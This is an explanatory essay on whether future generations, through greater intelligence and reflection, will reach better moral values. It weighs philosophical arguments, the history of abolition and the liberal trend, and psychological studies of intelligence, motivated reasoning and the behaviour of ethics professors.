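# Will a more intelligent future reflect its way to better values?

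## What is the hope that a more intelligent future will have better values?

People today disagree about moral questions whose answers would matter a great deal over a long future, such as how much animal suffering counts, whether it is good to create additional happy people, and whether humanity ought to carry life to other planets. A common response is to be patient, on the grounds that later generations will know more, think better and have far longer to work on these questions, so they will probably reach better answers and then act on them. Some people take this expectation as a reason to want humanity to survive, to put off large decisions, or to worry less about the flaws in present-day morals.

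The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord are among the hopeful. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay about what should follow the arrival of AI far more capable than humans, MacAskill recalls that the two of them have promoted a "long reflection", a safe and stable period in which humanity works out what a flourishing society would be. He now prefers a broader term, viatopia, for any intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. Part of his case is the bad record of utopias. Members of every generation have been confident that they knew what a perfect society looked like, and their descendants found the mistakes obvious. He expects our descendants to find our utopias abhorrent too. (This already assumes a piece of the hope, since the verdict of descendants corrects ours only if they are the better judges.)

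Several of the doubters hold suffering-focused views, which prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) uses the term for a range of views, most of which hold that other things matter too. Brian Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, doubts that there is a moral truth to find or that finding it would move anyone, and he expects future humans to do the wrong thing much of the time. Lukas Gloor, who also focuses on suffering, thinks it is largely irrelevant that our descendants could decide better than we can. One reason, given in a post that cites him, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, is that the worst futures are probably ones in which indifferent or malicious agents make the decisions.

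### Parfit on the youth of ethics

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains one of the classic statements of this hope. Near the end of the book, Parfit says that very few people have ever made non-religious ethics their life's work. Buddha and Confucius may have, as may some ancient Greeks and Romans. More than a thousand years later came a few more, including David Hume and Henry Sidgwick. After Sidgwick, most atheists who were professional moral philosophers wrote about the meaning of moral language rather than about which acts are right. By Parfit's reckoning, many people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960, and he called it the youngest and least advanced of the sciences. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that possible history were a day, civilisation so far would take up a fraction of a second.

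Parfit concludes that nobody can yet predict whether ethics will end in agreement, as mathematics does. Because nobody can know how ethics will develop, he writes, "it is not irrational to have high hopes". This argument makes the hope permissible but doesn't show that it will probably be fulfilled, and Parfit gives no odds.

Derek Parfit thought that some moral arguments make undeniable progress because they point to a fact whose moral significance everyone had overlooked. His main example is the non-identity problem. A large policy, such as one on energy, changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it changes which people exist. If the policy then causes a catastrophe, its victims cannot complain that it made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. The policy still seems wrong, but the ordinary principle against harming people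 does not explain why. Almost nobody had noticed this problem before, which suggests that there are more such discoveries to make.

The same example is also a little discouraging. Parfit looked for a principle that would solve the problem, failed to find one, and concluded that moral philosophers, now with more unsolved problems, were further from a unified theory than before. Reflection can turn up difficulties faster than it settles them. Perhaps any science looks like this early on, though the people working in it may find it hard to tell whether the situation is temporary.

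In *Non-Religious Ethics?*, Michael Rosen (2013) disputes Parfit's claim that belief in God prevented the free development of moral reasoning. He replies that the dominant tradition of Western Christianity held that human beings can recognise the good by their own reason, and never treated ethics as a list of arbitrary commands. Catholic thinkers felt free to take much of their ethics from Aristotle. Rosen also does not see agreement growing as religion recedes, because secular people too disagree about life and death, justice and equality. Almost everyone today agrees that slavery is wrong, but Rosen observes that the ancient world agreed just as widely that it was justifiable.

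If Rosen is right that ethics is an old subject, its lack of agreement is a worse sign than it would be in a discipline a few decades old. He has no doubt that the change in views about slavery was a huge moral improvement, but agreement may not have increased at all. So agreement among our descendants would not by itself show that they were right.

### The terms of the argument

Moral reflection means examining and revising one's moral views in the light of arguments, facts and other judgements. Moral philosophers most often describe its goal as reflective equilibrium, a state in which judgements about cases and general principles fit together after each has been adjusted in light of the other. John Rawls proposed this method of mutual adjustment and called it reflective equilibrium.

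Suppose someone believes that people must always keep their promises. She has promised to meet a friend at noon, and on the way she finds a cyclist lying injured in the road. She is sure she ought to stop. Her principle and her judgement now conflict, so she must revise one of them. She changes the principle, so that people must keep their promises unless doing so would leave somebody in serious danger. Then she tests the new principle on another case. A soldier has promised to hold a position, and holding it puts him in serious danger. If she thinks he should stay, she must revise the principle again. In a different case, she might keep the principle and give up the judgement.

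Rawls wanted the process to start from considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain from the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a narrow equilibrium only smooths out irregularities in the views a person began with. A wide one requires her to consider every principle that her judgements might plausibly fit, the arguments for each, and relevant findings from psychology, economics and the other sciences. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete this. That supports the hope for a more intelligent future, because if the task is too large for one human life, successors with more time and better minds should get further with it.

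A person can get further with the method without getting closer to the right answer. She has to start from what she already thinks, and a principle, however elegant, changes the outcome only if she comes to accept it. Philosophers disagree about whether her starting views should keep even a weak presumption in their favour, and some allow for something like a conversion, in which she abandons most of them.

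Moral progress is change for the better in moral beliefs, conduct or institutions, but what counts as "better" is disputed. The philosopher Dale Jamieson describes a "naïve conception" on which progress occurs when a later state is better than an earlier one, or when right acts become more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* points out that this works well only with a fixed standard, such as a single principle of right action, and few philosophers now think that any one theory supplies it. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell distinguish at least nine types of moral progress, including better moral concepts, better reasoning, better motivation and a better understanding of which beings matter morally. One type can advance while another does not. For example, people in Western societies are more willing than they were some decades ago to accept that animals have moral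 standing, but most still eat factory-farmed meat.

The hope assumes that future reflection will probably go well. It does not need progress to be inevitable, but the mere possibility of progress is not enough. Hegel and Marx thought that the laws of history made progress inevitable. Kant, on a reading that some scholars contest, thought it merely possible, provided that people reason well under favourable institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports an emerging consensus closer to Kant, that progress is possible, local and liable to reverse.

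What "better values" could mean depends on the dispute between moral realism and anti-realism. Moral realists, in the sense relevant here, hold that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) notes that some accounts drop the requirement of independence and ask only that some moral claims be true.) Anti-realists deny this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* sorts them into three camps:

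- Noncognitivists think that moral judgements do not aim at truth at all. To call stealing wrong is closer to expressing disapproval than to describing something.
- Error theorists think that moral judgements do aim at truth and always miss, because the world contains no such property as wrongness.
- Non-objectivists accept moral facts but think that those facts depend on us. A diamond consists of carbon whatever anybody believes about it, whereas its price of $1,000 depends on what people think it is worth. For the non-objectivist, moral facts are more like the price.

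For a moral realist, better values are those closer to the truth, and our descendants might discover them as they might discover a law of physics. An anti-realist needs another measure. One candidate is idealised values, which are the values a person would hold after reflecting under specified better conditions, such as full information. The pragmatist Philip Kitcher measures progress by the problems a society has overcome, which he calls "progress from" rather than "progress to". On his view, there may be no final set of values for later generations to get closer to.

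Whether someone is a moral realist or an anti-realist is a poor guide to whether they should be optimistic about future values. If moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks, then everyone can be wrong about them, even very intelligent people after a very long inquiry. And an anti-realist can consistently expect her descendants to understand their own values much better than she understands hers.

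### The hope as five steps

Written out as an argument, the hope has five steps:

1. Civilisation survives.
2. It gains far more capacity to reflect than people have now, through more time, more knowledge and greater intelligence.
3. It uses that capacity on moral questions.
4. Its moral views improve as a result.
5. It acts on the improved views in time.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. A long-lived civilisation might stagnate. A highly intelligent one might apply its intelligence to trade, war or entertainment instead of morality. People might reflect hard on morality but only get better at defending what they already believed. The last step requires people to care enough to act on their conclusions, and to reach them while they can still change events. Lock-in, an arrangement of values or power that later generations cannot practically undo, would prevent them from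 acting on good views.

Tomasik rejects a bolder version of the hope. Some people believe that sufficiently advanced minds will discover the moral truth and therefore do the right thing, so the right things will eventually happen as long as humanity survives and grows more intelligent. In this version, the first two steps remain and the other three follow automatically.

Spelling out the steps matters because of how probabilities combine. Suppose that each step is 80% likely, given that all the steps before it have succeeded. Then the probability of the whole chain is

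0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or about 33%. Someone could feel fairly confident at every stage and still have to conclude that the chain will more likely break than hold. At 90% per step the total is about 59%. To be 80% confident in the whole, one would need roughly 96% at each step. A single weak link does more damage still: with four steps at 95% and one at 30%, the total comes to about 24%.

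The 80% is an illustration, not an estimate. The condition "given that all the steps before it have succeeded" matters because the steps are surely connected. A civilisation that gets through its dangers may do so by being unusually good at cooperating, and the same skill could help it with steps three and five. Multiplying guesses made for each step in isolation may therefore give too low a result. The 33% is the chance that the future goes well in the particular way the hope describes. The remaining 67% includes futures that go well for other reasons, such as luck, a bargain between people who never come to agree, or present values that were already good enough.

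### Three claims to keep apart

When people discuss this hope, they often conflate three claims: that moral reflection will happen, that it will improve people's values, and that people today may therefore leave moral questions to their successors. The evidence for each is different. The claim that reflection will happen (the first three steps) is a forecast about survival, technology and what people will choose to do with their time. Whether it improves values (the fourth step) depends partly on what "improve" means and partly on how reflection affects people. Someone could be nearly certain that our descendants will debate morality endlessly without having any view on whether the debates will improve their values.

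The claim about leaving things to our successors is advice, and it doesn't follow from the other two claims. It needs the fifth step and further assumptions. Some moral questions need answers now, because an animal in a factory farm today gains nothing from a consensus that forms in a thousand years. Waiting also has to leave our successors able to choose, and present decisions may determine who does the reflecting, under what institutions, and with which options.

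The hopeful philosophers mostly do not give this advice. Parfit thought that ethics had barely begun, and he spent his career working on it. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill tentatively lists what would let a society steer itself well, including keeping a wide variety of futures possible, cultivating people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values, and organising public deliberation so that better arguments win over time. He presents these as conditions to aim for, which suggests he does not expect them to arise unaided, so this hope gives people living now more moral work to do.

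## Did reflection produce the moral progress of the past?

The fourth step of the hope is that moral views improve when people reflect on them, and for this step we at least have a historical record. Over the last few centuries most societies banned slavery, stopped torturing suspects and gave women the vote. If reflection caused these changes, more reflection should bring more of them. If something else caused them, such as industrial wealth or the outcome of a war, we can infer much less from the past about what our descendants will value.

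### The case for reflection

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks that moral progress comes from widening the circle of beings whose interests count, and that people can see by reasoning that they ought to widen it. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster 2019) gives a simple version of the argument. Someone starts with the judgement that she should respect the interests of people in her own tribe. She then realises that no morally relevant difference separates them from outsiders, so she should respect the outsiders' interests too. Similar reasoning can extend her concern to other nations and other species.

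The argument depends mainly on the premise that there is no relevant difference, which isn't a truth of logic. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks people reach such premises through intuition, which he considers a fallible way to discover moral truths. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) supports this view with an argument from the history of liberalism, by which he means a broad outlook that treats persons as moral equals, respects the dignity of individuals and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. He cites a fall in the European murder rate from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 now. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and by his count about half now are. As late as 1804, the sitting Vice President of the United States killed a former Treasury Secretary in a duel over disparaging remarks.

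The changes concern many different issues, but they run in the same direction, in nearly every country, and have done so for centuries. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that liberal values are correct and people have gradually found this out. (He is answering sceptics who trace moral beliefs to evolution, emotion or culture.)

He claims that the end of slavery was predictable because people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time, and people tend to abolish what they widely regard as seriously unjust. He doesn't suppose that injustice itself acts like a physical force. Moral beliefs become more accurate through reformers whose views are slightly better than their neighbours'. John Locke, for example, argued against persecuting people of other religions but thought that nobody should tolerate atheists. Once toleration among believers had become normal, later reformers could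 argue for extending it to atheists.

This mechanism is encouraging because it can work without anyone seeing the whole moral truth. It needs only people who are a little less biased than average and whom others listen to. Huemer expects there to be such people because he thinks intelligence and reflectiveness help people both to see through bad norms and to enter influential professions. But intelligent and influential people have defended bad norms too. Huemer himself quotes Aristotle approving of war as a way to acquire slaves.

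### Why slavery ended

Slavery is the obvious test, since hardly anyone now doubts that ending it was progress. Slavery is illegal in every country, although people still practise it in many places.

Huemer accepts that historians can usually name particular causes for the end of slavery in any one country, but he thinks it would be a strange coincidence if unrelated accidents had ended it everywhere. In the United States, for example, Abraham Lincoln fought the Civil War to preserve the union, and he issued the Emancipation Proclamation to help win it. The proclamation raised the morale of Union troops and led some slaves to escape, which weakened the South. Huemer thinks economic explanations have the same problem. Perhaps slavery suited farming and did not suit industry, but votes for women, the revulsion against torture and the decline in glorifying war would each need some other explanation.

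Countries influenced one another, which makes the coincidence smaller. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that many countries abolished slave trading and slave ownership under pressure from Britain. Reform movements also influenced one another. Hopster observes that slavery has tended to be a racist practice, so opposition to one encouraged opposition to the other, and that American campaigners for racial and sexual equality drew on a shared language of rights. The abolition dates that Huemer charts for 49 countries are therefore probably worth far fewer than 49 independent pieces of evidence.

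For the economics of abolition, Hopster relies on the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who found that people had disputed the morality of slavery well before the abolitionist movement gathered momentum. The movement succeeded only once its supporters could point to a competitive alternative, wage labour in a market economy. Slavery need not have become unprofitable first. The historian Seymour Drescher has argued that Britain's slave colonies were still profitable when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Abolition depended on people wanting it as well as on an alternative that made it look practical.

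Enslaved people fought to end slavery. In 1791 they rose in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, and by 1804 they had defeated Napoleon's army and founded Haiti. A large revolt in Jamaica began at the end of 1831, less than two years before Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the British Empire. Revolts made slavery more expensive to maintain and harder for people in Europe to ignore. They can't be the full explanation, though, since enslaved people also rebelled in ancient Rome, and slavery outlasted those revolts by many centuries. Unlike the Roman rebels, the later ones had a movement among free people that was ready to use their revolts as an argument for abolition.

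In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that abolition was contingent and could easily not have happened. He draws on historians such as Christopher Leslie Brown, who regards the British antislavery movement as an accident of its time. Many of its early campaigners came from a small religious group, the Quakers. If the British movement was an accident, and British pressure then spread abolition abroad, much of the worldwide change depended on British politics.

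Political accident could also have prolonged slavery. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Evan Williams, 2015) describes the Corwin Amendment to the US Constitution, which Congress passed in 1861 while Southern states were seceding. If the states had ratified it, the federal government would have had no power to abolish slavery, and no later amendment could have changed this.

We cannot rerun history to learn how likely abolition was. A defender of Huemer could say that a practice so hard to justify would always have attracted reformers, and that another country would have led if Britain had not. That may be right, but the delay might have been very long. Moral argument was probably necessary for abolition as it happened, but people had made such arguments for a long time with little effect. The arguments began to succeed under economic and political conditions they had not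 created.

### Explaining the wider trend

The same problem applies to the liberal trend as a whole. The World Values Survey, which compares attitudes across many countries, shows that as societies industrialise and then move into a knowledge economy, people generally shift from "traditional" to "secular-rational" values and from "survival" to "self-expression" values. Most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have looked bizarre two hundred years ago.

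Moorhouse and MacAskill offer three explanations of this convergence that don't involve people discovering what is right. One is that it may have been a single large shift in values that could easily have gone another way. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, they might be much more authoritarian.

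Alternatively, liberal and egalitarian views may suit industrial and post-industrial societies, perhaps because societies that hold them do better economically. In that case, the trend could stop when the economy changes enough. Forethought's example is a world in which AI does the work and human labour has no economic value.

The remaining explanation is pressure to conform, since shared values make trade easier and war less likely. People who conform outwardly often come to believe what they profess. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons today disapprove of it.

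These explanations can all be partly true, and they leave some room for reflection. Hopster, who rejects Huemer's moral truths, still thinks reasoning played a large part. People dislike treating like cases differently, so critics can press them when they do. Someone who loves dogs and eats meat may find it hard to say why dog fighting is abhorrent but factory farming is acceptable. She must find a relevant difference or change her mind about one of them. Hopster finds it plausible that many such conversations helped drive modern movements for equality. But he concedes that the demand for consistency does not determine which way people change their minds. They can also become consistent by caring about fewer beings, and some societies have done so.

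Hopster and Huemer therefore agree that reasoning contributed to moral progress, but disagree about whether people were discovering moral truths that exist independently of us. The hope that a more intelligent future will reflect its way to better values depends at least as much on whether reasoning could have had these effects without the wealth, trade and political luck that accompanied it.

### Why the past looks like a climb

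Most of us got our values from the same processes that produced modern society, so it is unsurprising that we prefer modern values to older ones. It is also trivially true that past values changed into present ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the liberal trend is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

A small calculation shows how strong the illusion could be. Suppose that a society's values wander at random for 100 steps, each of length 1 and equally likely to go in any direction. The average squared distance between its values after *t* steps and its values at the end is then

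100 − *t*

which is 100 at the start, 50 halfway through and 0 at the end. People who live at the end, and who rate earlier periods by how closely those periods resemble their own, will see a long and fairly steady improvement. They will see it wherever the walk happened to finish. In a world that Nazi Germany had conquered, historians might now be writing about the slow and difficult rise of authoritarian values.

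Huemer argues that the changes in values do not look random, because they occurred on so many issues and all fit one coherent outlook. Liberal values also seem to go against the biases that culture and evolution would give us, such as favouring our own group or admiring successful conquest. This gives us a reason to trust modern values beyond the fact that they are ours. But it assumes that a less partial view is more likely to be true, which someone with a more tribal morality would deny. And even if values moved in a definite direction, the cause may have been technology or trade rather than reflection.

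### When moral concern widens

Some species of water flea grow spines and a helmet, but only if they detect the chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows a flea down and takes energy to build, so growing it everywhere would be wasteful. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, think that human hostility to outsiders works in a similar way. People who grow up among signs of infectious disease, violence or fierce competition for resources tend to restrict their moral concern to their own group. Where these signs are weak or absent, concern can spread further. (They add that a dial may be a better picture than a switch, since moralities can be inclusive to different degrees.)

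Buchanan and Powell take part of their evidence from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money with a stranger. The stranger states beforehand which offers he would refuse, and if he refuses the actual offer, both get nothing. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in many societies and found that people from places with developed markets were much more likely to treat strangers fairly. Buchanan and Powell infer that markets teach people to see strangers as possible partners. But societies with and without markets also differ in many other ways, so the result fits their theory but doesn't establish it.

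Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good" because they think it is likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. Those conditions make it possible but don't guarantee it. It also requires incentives to cooperate with strangers, ways to travel and communicate, practice in seeing things from other people's perspective, and better moral concepts and reasoning, so reflection is one of several requirements. Buchanan later argued that widespread critical moral reasoning is also something of a luxury good, which *Debating Buchanan's Our Moral Fate* disputes.

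If this theory is right, moral gains can be lost. Buchanan and Powell expect concern to narrow again if the harsh conditions return, or if enough people merely believe they have. Powerful people sometimes have an interest in spreading that belief. Intelligence alone would therefore not protect the moral gains of a future civilisation. Very intelligent groups that feared one another or competed for scarce resources might have narrower sympathies than we do.

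### Regress, and victims who cannot protest

Huemer finds it difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberalism, but conduct has done so on a very large scale in factory farming. Factory farms did not exist in 1900. By 2025, according to Forethought, they were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year, or between eight and nine for every living human. About 200 million chickens die each day. If these animals can suffer, as chickens seem able to, an enormous new wrong appeared in the same century as many of the moral advances Huemer lists. Concern for animals has grown over the same period, so attitudes and conduct have moved in opposite directions.

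Other changes may also count as moral regress. Williams calculates that at least one and a half million people in American prisons would be free if the United States imprisoned people at the rate of Britain, Canada or Mexico. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that total utilitarians, who think the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, may count the move to smaller families as a huge loss. If American women had gone on having at least four children each, the country would now have more than a billion people. Most readers won't regard this as regress, and people are reluctant to point out regress when that means defending an unpopular view.

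Factory farming also differs from slavery in that the animals cannot campaign for themselves. Enslaved people, women, workers and colonised peoples protested, went on strike, organised and argued. Replying to Huemer, Hopster argues that if moral progress were like progress in mathematics, we would expect small groups of experts to work out non-obvious truths, but most of the people behind moral change belonged to interest groups demanding their due. He adds that moral views tend to change once a previously excluded group joins the discussion.

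If pressure from victims produced much of the moral progress of the past, that progress is a poor guide to how we will handle the questions that remain. Chickens cannot organise, and people who do not yet exist cannot complain about decisions that will harm them or prevent them from existing. Engineers may one day design digital minds that gladly accept servitude, and that servitude might still be wrong. In each case, someone else has to notice the problem and care about it without pressure from the victims.

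Moral argument can move people who are not themselves the victims, since free people campaigned against slavery and humans campaign for animals. Singer's arguments about animals depend on the kind of consistency that Hopster describes, and they have persuaded many people. But over the same period, animal farming has grown more than at any other time in history. This is probably the best available test of what moral argument can achieve when the victims have no power, and the results so far are not very encouraging.

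### Williams on undiscovered wrongs

Williams argues that our own society is probably committing some moral catastrophe without knowing it. By this he means serious wrongdoing that has a very large number of victims and involves many members of society. His inductive argument is that nearly every past society did such things while sincerely thinking itself decent. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, yet they crucified people and owned slaves. We can see our own remaining errors no better than they could see theirs, so we should expect to have some.

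He also argues from the number of ways to go wrong. A society can be mistaken about who matters morally, what harms them, what it owes to the poor, how it should punish, or what it owes to future generations. Suppose that we are 95% confident about each of 15 independent practices that it is not catastrophically wrong. The probability that we are right about all of them is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so we are more likely than not to be wrong somewhere. The practices need not look very bad one by one. The United States slaughters about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and the wrong of killing is proportional to consciousness, this is equivalent to killing a million people a year.

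Williams assumes moral realism, and his 15 practices are not really independent. He still thinks 46% is too high, because a full list would be much longer and we should be less than 95% sure about some of the items. More awkwardly, the inductive argument relies on our own judgment of the past. We can say the Romans were wrong about slavery only if we are right about it, so anyone who makes the argument already accepts that later people sometimes judge better than earlier ones.

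This gives the hope modest support. Our descendants may well see wrongs that we overlook. But the induction applies to them too, so they will probably have blind spots they cannot detect. Williams allows that some generation may eventually get everything right, and he expects its parents to have got nearly everything right. Greater power could delay this by making more mistakes possible. At 99% confidence on each of 15 independent questions, a society has an 86% chance of avoiding every error. If new technology, such as the ability to create digital minds, raises the number of questions to 100, the chance drops to about 37%.

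Williams wants present societies to prepare to correct their moral mistakes. He thinks they should treat intellectual progress, especially in ethics, as urgent enough to justify sacrifices on the scale of a war. He also wants them to save resources to pay for reforms and compensation, and to write laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them. He admits that some of these measures could themselves be wrong, for instance if they restrict people's freedom too much. And he does not think that preparing later generations to find our mistakes makes us blameless for them, because a catastrophe continues until somebody stops it.

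## Do cleverer and more reflective people judge and act better?

We can't separate the historical effects of reflection from those of the wealth, trade and political luck that came with it, but psychologists can compare people within the same society. If intelligence and reflection improve moral views, clever people should on average have better views than their neighbours, and people who study ethics for a living should have better views still. Researchers have tested several versions of this prediction, using very different standards for what counts as better.

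### Intelligence and liberal attitudes

*Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (Deary, Batty and Gale, 2008) used a representative sample of 7,070 British people born in 1970, who took intelligence tests at age 10 and answered questions about their social attitudes at age 30. The researchers treated opposition to racism, support for working women, social liberalism and trust in the democratic political system as signs of a single underlying trait, because people who held one of these attitudes tended to hold the others. Children with higher scores were considerably more likely to show this trait at 30. Educational qualifications explained part of the link, but occupational class explained none of it.

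"Better" here means liberal and antitraditional, as the word "enlightened" in the title shows. Anyone who agrees with Huemer that liberal values are correct can read the result as evidence that intelligence helps people find moral truths. But bright children may just be quicker to pick up the opinions of the educated people around them, which in late twentieth-century Britain were mostly liberal. A bright child in Aristotle's Athens would probably have picked up the educated opinion that slavery was natural. One British cohort can't distinguish between these explanations, but we could do so by repeating the study in societies where educated people hold very different values.

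### Favouring one's own side

People tend to judge more favorably the evidence and arguments that support what they already believe. Psychologists call this myside bias. In this research, "better" reasoning means applying the same standard whichever side benefits.

In one experiment, American participants read that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought that the United States should ban it. Other participants read the same statistics about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51% thought that Germany should ban it. (The statistics were real and described the Ford Explorer.) Participants with above-average intelligence for the group were just as biased as the rest.

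Other studies found the same pattern. Smokers were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and people who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer. Researchers looked at 15 such issues in a large group of students and found that the bias was no smaller among the more intelligent half on any of them.

Most participants in this research were university students, who vary less in intelligence than the general population, so any effect of intelligence is harder to detect. If intelligence and even-handedness had a correlation of 0.3 in the whole population, the correlation would be about 0.16 in a group with half the usual spread of intelligence. A study of 100 such students would miss it more often than not. That could explain some of the null results, though probably not one that held across 15 issues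 in a large sample. Another objection is that some myside bias is reasonable, because someone with good grounds for her opinion should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it.

Intelligence does help when people know that they have to put their opinions aside. For example, many people reject the argument "All things that are smoked are good for the health; cigarettes are smoked; therefore, cigarettes are good for the health." The conclusion follows from the premises, but people say that it doesn't because they know the conclusion is false. When experimenters tell participants to assume that the premises are true and judge only the logic, more intelligent participants do better. They seem better able to override their beliefs, but they don't do so unless something prompts them to.

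This matters for the kind of moral progress Hopster describes, in which critics press people to treat like cases alike. Each participant in the car experiment saw only one of the two cars, so nobody had to confront the inconsistency. In ordinary life, people also tend to come across cases one at a time. A more intelligent society might be very good at resolving inconsistencies but still need someone to point them out.

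### Numeracy and politics

A more pessimistic theory is that intelligence makes partisanship worse, because clever people are better at finding reasons for what they want to believe. The best-known evidence comes from the legal scholar Dan Kahan. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, which is skill in reasoning with numbers, and then asked them to interpret the results of a fictional experiment. Some participants saw a trial of a new skin cream:

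| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream did worse than those who did not, since about 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users. The cream can seem to work at first glance because far more of its users got better than got worse. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both of the usual shortcuts would lead to the wrong answer. For some other participants they swapped the column headings. For others they kept the numbers but presented them as crime going up or down in cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns.

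Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. With the skin cream, people with higher numeracy did better, and their politics made no difference. With the gun ban, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. Among highly numerate people, those whose side the data supported were 45 percentage points more likely to read the data correctly than those whose side it contradicted. Among people with low numeracy, the gap was 25 points. These gaps differed by 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so even the original estimate was imprecise.

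Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people put in the effort only when the easy answer is unwelcome. A liberal has a reason to check the arithmetic if, at first glance, the table seems to show that the gun ban increased crime. If it seems to show that the ban reduced crime, she stops there. This may even be sensible for her, because her opinion about gun control has almost no effect on policy, but she could lose friends over an opinion they dislike.

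In this experiment, judging better means reading a table correctly, which is a matter of fact. But moral reflection depends on such facts, because people who agree that a policy should save lives still need to know whether it does.

Other researchers soon reported that they could not reproduce the result. A guest writer on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project (2017) asked whether one of these early failures was a convincing replication, and Kahan suggested that some studies had used small and unrepresentative samples. To meet this objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that the panel was suitable. They used Kahan's numbers and covered five topics, including immigration,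 taxation and gun control.

People were again about 9 percentage points more accurate when the right answer suited their politics. But the same increase in numeracy raised accuracy by 11.1 points when the answer was welcome and by 11.0 when it was unwelcome. On gun control, the bias appeared only among the less numerate half, the reverse of Kahan's finding, although the difference between the halves could have been due to chance. Stagnaro and colleagues list one successful independent replication, in Australia, six that failed and three with mixed results.

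Some later results are more favourable to Kahan. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 American adults recruited online. They found the effect when they sorted people by their prior beliefs about gun control, but not when they sorted them by political identity. Stagnaro and colleagues had also checked for prior beliefs, in a larger and more representative sample, and did not find the effect. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, more numerate people were better at telling apart the outcomes of two fictional studies, but the data were inconclusive on whether numeracy changed how far people leaned towards their own attitudes.

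Cleverness probably doesn't make people more partisan, or at least does so only in special conditions. People of all abilities seem to lean towards their own side. Cleverer people on both sides of a dispute get more answers right, but the gap between the sides doesn't reliably shrink with ability.

Ideological bias shrinks when the evidence is easier to read. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave British participants fictional data and asked whether German towns that had relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms saw more or less support for Islamic extremism. Participants were more accurate when the answer fitted their ideology. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced this bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. Part of the bias therefore seems to come from people relying on their beliefs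 when a problem is hard. More capable minds would find fewer such problems hard, which gives some support to the hope that a more intelligent future would reach better values, at least where a moral dispute depends on facts.

### Ethics professors

Intelligence tests don't measure how much somebody has thought about morality. Ethics professors have spent years thinking about it, so the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared them with other academics. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), they surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, such as voting, giving to charity, donating blood, eating meat and keeping in touch with one's mother. They judged behaviour by whether it was commonly thought good and whether it matched the professor's own stated views. They checked some behaviour directly, for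 example by looking up voting records and sending the professors emails that appeared to come from students.

The ethicists often had stricter opinions. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 60% of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But the three groups showed no statistically significant difference in whether they said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal. Schwitzgebel and Rust review the whole series of studies in *The Behavior of Ethicists* and report that ethicists on average behaved no differently from comparable professors. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Role of the Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel (2013) adds that they were no more likely to return library books, pay the conference registration fees they owed or behave politely at conferences.

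Schönegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They too found that ethicists had stricter views and mostly behaved like the other professors, though the German-speaking ethicists were more likely to be vegetarian.

These studies could easily miss a modest effect. If about 40% of people in each group do something, a comparison between 198 ethicists and 208 other philosophers has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points. A 5-point improvement would usually go unnoticed on any one question, although it should begin to show if it appeared on many. The professors also chose their subject, and perhaps some people take up ethics because they find it hard to behave well, and would have behaved worse without it. Still, a large benefit from a career in ethics should have shown up somewhere, so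 Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* seems to go too far in denying that such studies can answer the question at all.

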